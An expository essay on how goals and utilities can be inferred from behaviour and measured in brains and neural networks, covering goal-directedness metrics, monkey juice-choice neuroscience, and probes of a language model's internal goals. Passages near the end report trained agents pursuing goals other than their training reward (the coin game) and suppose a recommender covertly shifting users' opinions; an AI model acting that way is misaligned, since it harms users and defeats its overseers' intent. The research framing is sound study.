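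Even a rational agent's goal can be unclear if we don't know its beliefs. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat it, but he has been betting very confidently. She stays in the game. She may want the money and believe she will probably win, because the odds favour her. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win a large sum, and believe she will probably lose, because he seems so confident.

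Richens and Everitt could extract an agent's model of the world from its choices because they already knew its goal. Levine notes that without further assumptions, we can't infer both the goal and the model from behaviour. Seeing Alice play when she knows Bob's cards would help. If she were a program, we could also read her code to see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, provided we knew what the variables stood for.

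### The intentional stance

The device in the umbrella example raises a different problem. We may need to ask whether an agent has a goal before we ask which goal it has.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that we are justified in attributing goals and beliefs to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He called this taking the intentional stance. We take it towards a chess program when we assume that the program wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move. When we predict a planet's orbit from its mass and velocity, we take what Dennett called the physical stance.

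The AI researcher Richard Sutton used this idea in 2016 to complete a definition of intelligence by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. McCarthy had called intelligence the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world, but this doesn't specify what it means to have a goal. According to Matuschak's *Rich Sutton*, Sutton's answer is that a goal-seeking system is one that we understand better through its outcomes than through its mechanisms. A thermostat is therefore goal-seeking for someone who lives in the house and wants to know how warm it will be, but not for the technician who has come to repair it.

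If a system has goals only relative to an observer, then under McCarthy's definition its intelligence is also relative to an observer. This is awkward, since a system could lose both merely because somebody worked out how it operates. A being who could calculate the movement of every atom would not need to attribute goals to anything.

Dennett replied that such a being would miss something real. He imagined Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he placed an order, but wouldn't notice that many different movements could have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. This is a good reason to think that goals are more than a convenience for observers who know too little to predict behaviour without them. But it doesn't give us a way to judge how strongly a system's behaviour supports the claim that it has a goal.

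### Agents against devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the two stances into rival hypotheses. A device hypothesis directly describes what a system does in response to each input. An agent hypothesis specifies a function that the system optimises and derives the system's behaviour from that function. Bayes's rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent, given only its behaviour. The paper illustrated the method with objects moving around a small grid.

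As a simplified example, suppose a maze has 32 squares and four possible moves from each, and an object always takes the shortest route to one particular square. Describing the object as a device, by listing its move in every square, takes 32 × 2 = 64 bits. Describing it as an agent takes 5 bits to name the target and perhaps another 15 for a general method of finding the shortest route. If each bit halves a hypothesis's initial probability, the agent hypothesis is 2⁴⁴ times as probable as the device hypothesis. For an object that always moves east until it hits a wall, the device description "go east" might take 5 bits, against 20 for the agent description, and the device hypothesis would be 2¹⁵ times as probable.

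This seems to conflict with the finding that a device is always almost as simple as any other explanation, but I required the device to list its moves one by one. If the device could be any program, it could contain the method for finding the shortest route, and the agent's enormous lead in simplicity would shrink to a few bits. The comparison therefore shows that planning towards a target is a much shorter description than a list of moves, but it can't rule out a goalless program that does the same thing.

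### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much it helps to predict an agent's behaviour if we suppose that it is pursuing a given goal. To answer this they need a prediction for agents at every level of skill. For each level of success, they use the most random policy that achieves it, which assumes as little as possible about the agent beyond its goal and its competence. In a single decision, this is the noisily rational policy π_β with a suitable β. For an agent choosing among k actions, the maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, of its policy π is

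MEG(π) = max over β of [average of ln π_β(action)] − ln(1/k).

The average is over the situations the agent meets and the actions it takes in them. The last term is the score for predicting every action with equal probability, so MEG measures the improvement over random guessing.

In their small case, a mouse starts between two squares, one of which contains cheese. It can tell which one, and it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The best prediction is the one that also gives the cheese 80%, which means a β of ln 2, or about 0.69. Its average score is

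0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Guessing at random scores ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is about 0.19. A β of 2 would predict that the mouse finds the cheese 98% of the time and would score −0.82, worse than guessing.

MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. After 20 trials, a mouse with a MEG of 0.19 gives on average about 3.9 nats of evidence, or odds of about 47 to 1. A mouse that always finds the cheese gives odds of about a million to one.

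Doubling every utility doesn't change the measure, because halving β then gives the same prediction. An agent scores zero for any goal it can't affect. If we don't know the goal, we can try a range of candidates and take the highest score. The table shows this for five mice and two candidate goals.

| What the mouse does | MEG for getting the cheese | MEG for ending up on the left |
|---|---|---|
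| Always goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always goes left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0 |

The mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the maximum score because avoiding the cheese takes just as much control as finding it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that we could give such a mouse a negative score instead. That would distinguish it from a mouse that seeks cheese, but we still wouldn't know whether it dislikes cheese or wants cheese and always chooses wrongly.

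The choice of candidate utilities matters a great deal. If the list included every possible utility over the mouse's whole history, any mouse with fixed habits would score perfectly on at least one of them, by the same construction that lets any behaviour be described as utility maximisation.

MEG can't always distinguish means from ends either. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's choices affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, the agent's MEG score must be at least as high for the nearer outcome as for the distant one. For example, if the mouse's choices affect its survival only through whether it eats, it will look at least as intent on eating as on surviving.

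### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In some of their example mazes, the mouse's choices make no difference, either because there is no cheese or because a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random wandering is then as good as any other strategy, so we can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that isn't.

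MEG is zero in such cases, which seems right to me. The mouse may badly want cheese, but this maze gives us no evidence of it, so we should try another. A related method, by Tom Everitt and colleagues, first measures what an agent is able to do and then checks how fully it uses those abilities. This helps distinguish an agent that doesn't care from one that can't succeed.

Rajcic and Søgaard have a better argument about how finely we describe a goal. The mouse might want cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or only the protein in it. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. We can test some of these differences, for example by putting cheddar on one side and mozzarella on the other, but we can always invent a finer distinction that we haven't tested yet.

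They also describe two mice competing for the same cheese. If one moves away from it, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on what it thinks the other will do, and the calculations soon become unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a serious practical limit on the measure, but being hard to calculate doesn't make a quantity subjective. Universal intelligence has a definite value once we fix the reference machine, even though no one can compute it.

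MacDermott and colleagues start from Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard's main argument is that several attributions may predict equally well, and then none of them is the only correct one. They conclude that a score describes how well a system fits a model somebody chose, not a property of the system alone.

I think this is true, but less damaging than it sounds. A train's speed also depends on whether we measure it from the platform or from another train, yet everyone who uses the same reference point should get the same figure. Similarly, observers who agree on a candidate goal, the available actions and what the mouse can perceive will calculate the same MEG from the same behaviour. If someone wrongly assumed that the mouse couldn't smell the cheese, the mouse's success would soon show that the model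 was wrong.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. They would prefer to watch how goal-directed behaviour develops in realistic simulations, looking for features such as persistence. But an observer who calls a system persistent has to say what goal it is persistently pursuing, so this method also needs candidate goals.

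A relative score can be enough for practical purposes. Someone who suspects that a video recommendation program is changing its users' opinions can test how well that candidate goal predicts the program's choices. A high score would be a reason to investigate, even if the program's designers could explain the same behaviour as an attempt to increase viewing time. But if both goals predict the same choices in every situation, we cannot tell from the program's behaviour which one it has.

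## Can utility be measured inside a brain or a neural network?

When two goals would lead to the same choices in every situation, researchers can only try to tell them apart by looking inside the agent. An internal utility is supposed to rank the agent's options and cause its choices, so researchers can record activity in a brain, or read the numbers in an artificial network, and check whether anything there does both.

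### What would count as finding one

A signal has to meet three conditions to count as an internal utility:

- It puts different kinds of goods on one scale, so that an amount of one can match an amount of another.
- It follows preference and not just sensation. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* describes neurons that respond to the smell of a juice but respond less once the animal has drunk its fill. The smell is the same, but the animal no longer wants the juice as much.
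- Altering it changes the agent's choices in a predictable direction.

Without the last condition, too many things would qualify. Monkeys lick for longer when they expect more juice, for example, but licking isn't their utility because it doesn't determine what they choose.

### Neurons that track the value of juice

The best-known candidates for a utility signal in the brain are cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. In *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) recorded the activity of 931 cells there while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts.

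They first needed the exchange rate between the juices, which they estimated from the monkeys' choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, use a formula for this. If we ignore the order in which the juices appear, it is

probability of choosing B = Φ(a₀ + a₁ × ln(drops of B / drops of A)).

The function Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The constants a₀ and a₁ are the values that best fit the choices. The monkey is indifferent when the ratio of drops is e^(−a₀/a₁), and a₁ measures how consistently it chooses.

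In one of Padoa-Schioppa and Assad's sessions, a drop of the preferred juice A was worth 4.1 drops of juice B. If a₁ was 3, the monkey would choose B over one drop of A 2% of the time when offered two drops of B, 17% for three drops, 47% for four and 87% for six.

Some of the cells responded to the value of one of the juices on offer, others to the type of juice the monkey chose, and others to the value of whatever it chose. A cell of the last kind should respond about equally when the monkey takes one drop of A and when it takes four drops of B, whereas a cell that measured volume would respond much more to the four drops. The signals also didn't depend on whether a juice was on the left or right, or which way the monkey moved its eyes.

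The chosen-value cells are good evidence of a common scale, but they reflect a decision the monkey has already made. The cells for individual offers could feed into the decision, but each responds to only one juice. Within a session, a juice's value rises with its amount, so it is hard to tell from one of these cells alone whether it tracks value or quantity.

In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (2007), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad reported that a cell's response to one juice usually doesn't depend on what else is available. If the signal for apple juice changed whenever the alternative changed from grape to peach, a monkey could easily have inconsistent preferences, such as apple over grape, grape over peach and peach over apple.

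However, the cells adjust to the range of values on offer. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* explains that a cell's firing rate rises linearly with value, but less steeply when the range is wider. If a cell adds 20 spikes a second between the worst and best offers, two drops might produce all 20 when two is the maximum but only four when the maximum is ten. The monkeys' preferences stay the same, so the rest of the circuit must correct for the change. A researcher therefore can't read a utility from the firing rate without knowing what the animal has recently been offered.

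Brain imaging in people covers a wider range of goods. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* lists studies in which activity in overlapping regions followed the value of money, smells, tastes, faces and natural scenes. In one study, part of the frontal cortex tracked the rate at which people traded money for a look at attractive faces. The paper still questions whether all values share a common currency. Imaging can't easily settle this, because each point in a scan averages over a huge number of neurons, so separate groups of neurons for money and faces could look like a single signal.

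### Dopamine and the shape of utility

The shape of a utility function shows how much each extra unit of something is worth. In *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) measured this shape in two monkeys and then looked for it in the monkeys' dopamine neurons.

The experimenters gave 0.1 ml of juice a utility of 0 and 1.2 ml a utility of 1. On one day a monkey was indifferent between 0.76 ml for certain and an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml, so 0.76 ml had a utility of 0.5. The certain amount it valued the same as an even chance of 0.1 or 0.76 ml had a utility of 0.25, and the experimenters repeated this process to draw a curve. The curve was steepest in the middle, so an extra 0.15 ml was worth most to the monkeys for medium amounts of juice. It also predicted how the monkeys would value 12 new gambles.

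Dopamine neurons respond when a reward is better than the animal expected. This response is a prediction error, like those in theories of perception, but about reward. Monkeys received the outcomes of three gambles, each with an even chance of two amounts: 0.1 or 0.4 ml, 0.5 or 0.8 ml, and 0.9 or 1.2 ml. Each gamble's larger amount is 0.15 ml above its average, so a prediction error measured in volume would be the same for all three. The response to 0.8 ml was about twice as large as those to 0.4 and 1.2 ml, which matches the steep middle of the monkeys' utility curve.

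This result is impressive because Stauffer and colleagues worked out the curve from the monkeys' choices, then found it in neural responses to juice the monkeys hadn't chosen. But for disappointments, the responses of the neurons as a group did not clearly follow the curve. The signal also measures a change rather than a level, so a fully expected drink produces little response, however much the monkey values it.

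Dopamine could still help teach the brain a utility. When Stauffer and colleagues fed the recorded responses into a simulated learner, it learned a higher value for an even chance of 0.1 or 1.2 ml than for an even chance of 0.5 or 0.8 ml. The two gambles have the same average, and the monkey also preferred the riskier one. Stauffer and colleagues note that this doesn't show that dopamine neurons are the original source of the utility.

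### Changing a choice with electricity

These recordings cannot show that a value signal causes a choice. Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues tested for causation in 2020 by passing small currents through electrodes in the orbitofrontal cortex. *New insight into how brain neurons influence choices* (Bhandari, 2020) describes their two experiments.

In one experiment, the monkey saw both juices together and a low current made the cells for both fire faster. Because the cells adjust to the range of offers, the same increase in firing adds more value to the juice with the wider range. Suppose the cells for each juice add 20 spikes a second across its range, and offers are worth 0 to 4 units for juice A and 0 to 10 for juice B. Each extra spike a second then represents 0.2 units of A or 0.5 units of B. A current that adds four spikes a second to each raises the value of A by 0.8 units and B by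 2, so the monkey should choose B more often. The monkeys did shift towards the juice with the wider range.

In the other experiment, the juices appeared one at a time. A stronger current during one offer disrupted the monkey's valuation of that juice, and the monkey became more likely to choose the other one.

The 2022 experiments used much weaker currents, which had almost no effect during the first offer. During the second offer, they made the monkeys' choices less consistent but did not change the exchange rate. In the formula, this corresponds to a lower a₁ with the same point of indifference. If a₁ fell from 3 to 2, the monkey that chose six drops of B over one of A 87% of the time would do so only 78% of the time. A monkey can't compare two offers until it has seen both, so Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the area helps to compare values as well as to represent them.

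The shift towards the wider range is the most persuasive of these results, because a general disturbance such as distraction wouldn't explain its direction. There is now decent evidence that when monkeys choose between juices, a signal with most of the features of an internal utility affects their choice.

Experiments in rodents have been less consistent. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018) switched off part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats, and their choices between goods didn't change. The same treatment did affect how the rats worked for food in another task, so the inactivation had succeeded. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) found that inactivating a nearby part of the orbitofrontal cortex made the exchange rate between juices erratic. In *Orbitofrontal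 cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found that rats needed both the orbitofrontal cortex and a region deeper in the brain for another version of the choice task.

One possible explanation is that animals need the orbitofrontal cortex only when they have to work out a value. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals can do without it when they have experienced the values directly. They ask whether its main job might be to make predictions rather than signal values.

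### Choosing without values

Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain normally computes values. An early abstract by Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv, quoted on *Marginal Revolution* in 2020, proposed "that value is not represented in the brain". The published version, *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), is slightly more cautious. It denies that brains, by default, represent value on a common scale and use it to make choices.

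Hayden and Niv accept that the activity of many neurons rises and falls with value. But economists define value through choices, which limits what we can conclude from this correlation. A monkey that is about to get its favourite juice will probably also be more attentive, more excited and quicker to move, and a neuron could be tracking any of these.

They suggest that animals may learn directly what to do. Suppose a learner practises choosing between A, which gives 10 drops, and B, which gives 9. Separately, it practises choosing between C, which gives 2, and D, which gives 1. If it just strengthens whichever choice did better than usual in each task, it will learn to take A and C and to avoid B and D. We then offer it B or C for the first time. A learner that had stored values would compare 9 with 2 and take B, but this one is likely to take C.

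Foraging animals may have another way to choose without a common scale. A forager often meets one thing at a time and only has to decide whether to pursue it or move on, so it can collect reasons for and against that one action. But to decide well, it also needs some idea of what else it might find. If it compares the total of those reasons with a threshold that depends on its other prospects, the total starts to look like a value again.

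Supporters of neural values cite the stimulation experiments in response. Ballesta and colleagues list several rival accounts, including one in which the brain never explicitly compares values, and say that no causal evidence supports any of them. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, describe the orbitofrontal cortex as a "value-making" network, which would let it construct values when an animal needs them.

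The two sides may both be right about different situations. Stauffer's monkeys had more than 10,000 trials with each gamble, and an animal with that much practice at trading juices has good reason to learn an exchange rate between them. Its behavior in the lab is therefore weak evidence that it uses one in the wild. Value signals may also have a function other than guiding choice. In rats performing a task designed to separate learning from choosing, signals in the orbitofrontal cortex seemed to help the animals learn from rewards and did not drive their choices directly.

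### Edgeworth's pleasure meter

We might not be able to tell how much a monkey enjoys the juice even from a perfect record of the signals behind its choices. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a "hedonimeter" that would continuously record how much pleasure a person feels. The area under the resulting curve would be the person's total happiness over that period.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin revived the idea in 1997, using people's own reports instead of the machine. A person rates how good or bad each moment feels, and the total experienced utility of an episode is the sum of these ratings over time. The table shows two imaginary medical procedures, with discomfort rated from 0 to 10 every minute.

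| Procedure | Discomfort in each minute | Total | Average of worst and last minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3, 5, 7, 7 | 22 | 7 |
| Long | 3, 5, 7, 7, 4, 2, 1 | 29 | 4 |

The long procedure is clearly worse, since it consists of the short one plus three more unpleasant minutes. But people tend to remember such episodes by something like the value in the last column. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman found in 1996 that patients' memories of a colonoscopy depended mainly on the worst moment and the final few minutes, and hardly at all on how long it lasted. A patient who had both procedures might therefore choose to repeat the long one. Inferring experienced utility from that choice, or from what the patient said afterwards, would then give the wrong answer.

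Adding up ratings requires strong assumptions. Zero has to mean neither good nor bad, and a minute at a given rating has to count the same whenever it occurs. The numbers also have to be in the right proportions. Suppose a patient thinks one minute of pain at 7 is as bad as four minutes at 3. Two minutes at 7 are then as bad as eight minutes at 3, and so worse than five minutes at 3. But adding up the ratings gives 14 for the two minutes at 7 and 15 for the five minutes at 3, which makes the five minutes seem worse. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin deal with this by rescaling the ratings to fit such judgements about intensity and duration, so the measurement again depends on somebody's judgement.

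### Wanting and liking

Kent Berridge's research suggests that a real hedonimeter based on dopamine would measure the wrong thing, even though dopamine closely follows the utility curve. Rats in his research still made the facial movements of liking after losing almost all their dopamine.

Berridge measures liking by facial movements rather than choices. Rats, apes and human babies all tend to lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. In rats, injecting an opioid drug into one spot of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens increases the liking reactions to sugar. In most of the rest of that structure, the same drug makes rats eat more without showing more liking. If Berridge is right, a utility inferred from eating would rise in both cases, but enjoyment would rise only in the first.

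Wanting can even change before an animal has any experience to base the change on. In 2013 Mike Robinson and Berridge taught rats to expect a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea whenever a metal lever appeared. The rats hated the water and kept away from the lever. The experimenters then gave them drugs that made their bodies react as if they were short of salt. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although every squirt they remembered had been disgusting.

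These findings suggest that there are at least two quantities to measure, and that finding one in the brain doesn't tell us the other. *Economic and social values in the brain* similarly distinguishes a reward's value during consumption, its anticipated value and its value in a decision. Facial movements show that a rat reacts to sugar as something good, but they aren't a complete hedonimeter either, because a sceptic could still ask whether the rat feels anything.

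### Comparing two individuals

Even if we could measure pleasure accurately in each individual, we couldn't tell whether one monkey enjoyed its juice more than another. Assigning 1.2 ml of juice a utility of 1 for both monkeys was only a convention. Stauffer and colleagues say that comparisons between individuals are generally implausible without common reference points, so they didn't average the results of their two animals.

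Brain recordings don't provide a common unit for comparing utility between individuals. If a reward adds 20 spikes a second in one monkey and 40 in another, the second may like it twice as much, or its brain may just use more spikes to signal the same degree of liking.

Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest increase a person can notice, and counting each unit equally for everyone. Suppose one person can distinguish 40 levels of pleasure between neutral and the best she has ever felt, and another can distinguish only 20. By Edgeworth's rule, her best moment is twice as good as his. But she may just be better at telling her feelings apart, as a wine taster can distinguish more wines without enjoying them more. Nobody has found a way to test whether one person's unit equals another's without already relying on some comparison between people.

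### Values, rewards and learned goals in networks

Artificial networks should be easier to examine than brains, since researchers can read and change every number inside them. But three things are easy to confuse. An explicit value estimate is a program's forecast of future reward. A training reward is the score that the training procedure uses to adjust the program. A learned goal is whatever the trained program steers towards.

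The table applies these to a game in which a program earns points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin is always at the far right.

| Quantity | In the coin game | Does changing it after training change behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Value estimate | A forecast of the points still to come | Only if the program uses it to choose |
| Training reward | The points for reaching the coin | No, unless training continues or the program can see the points |
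| Learned goal | Possibly "reach the coin" or "go right" | Yes, if researchers can find and edit it |

A Q-learning program stores a value estimate for each action in each situation and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Raising an estimate can change what the program does, so it has an internal utility, which its designers built in. Other programs consist of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates values and uses them to train the actor. After training, an engineer can delete the critic without affecting the actor's choices. The actor may have learned directly what to do, as Hayden and Niv think animals do.

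Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that people often confuse the training reward with the learned goal. In a typical method, the program plays a game, and the training procedure then adjusts its network to make the actions that led to high rewards more likely. The reward determines the size and direction of the adjustment. The network needn't be able to observe the reward, let alone have it as a goal. Training strengthens whatever computation produced the successful actions, whether that computation amounts to "go right" or "get points".

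Turner also argues that understanding reward isn't enough to make an agent pursue it. A person may know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and avoid it for that reason, because she cares about other things and doesn't want the drug to change that.

Levine cites experiments by Lauro Langosco and colleagues that support this. They trained an agent on a game like the one in the table and then moved the coin. The agent often ran past the coin to the far right. It still played skilfully but pursued a different goal from the one that had earned it points.

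The argument shows that we can't infer a trained agent's goal from its reward, so researchers have to look for the goal in the network itself. A trained network might still learn to pursue reward, as AIXI does by definition, if plans aimed at the score kept succeeding. Levine thinks a theory that could predict an agent's goals from its training would be an important advance.

### Looking for a goal inside a language model

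Arghal, Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026). The model received a complete text map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open spaces to mazes.

The model did worse on larger and more crowded grids, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. It also succeeded every time it had to fetch a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned during training to associate keys with progress in games.

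They then trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. The best probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly. They often marked several squares as the goal, but their single best guess was on average less than two steps from the real goal.

The researchers could then check whether moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstruction of the model's own map. On average, 58% were. Some apparent failures to pursue the goal might therefore come from a mistaken belief about where it was. But with only four possible moves, an inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance, so 58% probably overstates the share of errors that mistaken beliefs explain.

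The model's activity also contained information about its plans. After the model reasoned in writing, a probe could predict its next move 66% of the time, compared with 42% before it reasoned and 25% for guessing. The probe predicted longer plans better before the reasoning, but even then it predicted seven moves in a row only 4% of the time. The map also became less accurate after reasoning, perhaps because the model needed less of it once it had chosen its next move.

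Trying to change the model's behaviour was much less successful. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a run where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This changed its moves only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the answer. Changing a single layer at the kind of position where the probes had decoded the map had no effect. So the probes found information about the goal but did not show that the model used it in that form.

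Rajcic and Søgaard object more generally that a probe reflects its trainer's idea of a goal, because it has to be trained on examples labelled in advance. An experiment that changes behaviour is less open to this objection, because the agent's response doesn't depend on the labels.

In 2023, Ulisse Mini, Turner and colleagues experimented on a small network trained to find cheese in mazes. They identified 11 channels, or groups of numbers inside the network, that tracked where the cheese was. They could partly control where the network went by editing these channels. The network also had other goals that depended on the situation, such as reaching the corner where the cheese had usually been in training.

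A utility would have to represent how much an agent wants its goal, and editing where the agent thinks the goal is doesn't measure that. A closer equivalent of the juice experiments would use the activity from which Mazeika and colleagues read a language model's utilities. Researchers could increase that activity for one outcome and check whether the model became willing to give up more of something else to get that outcome.
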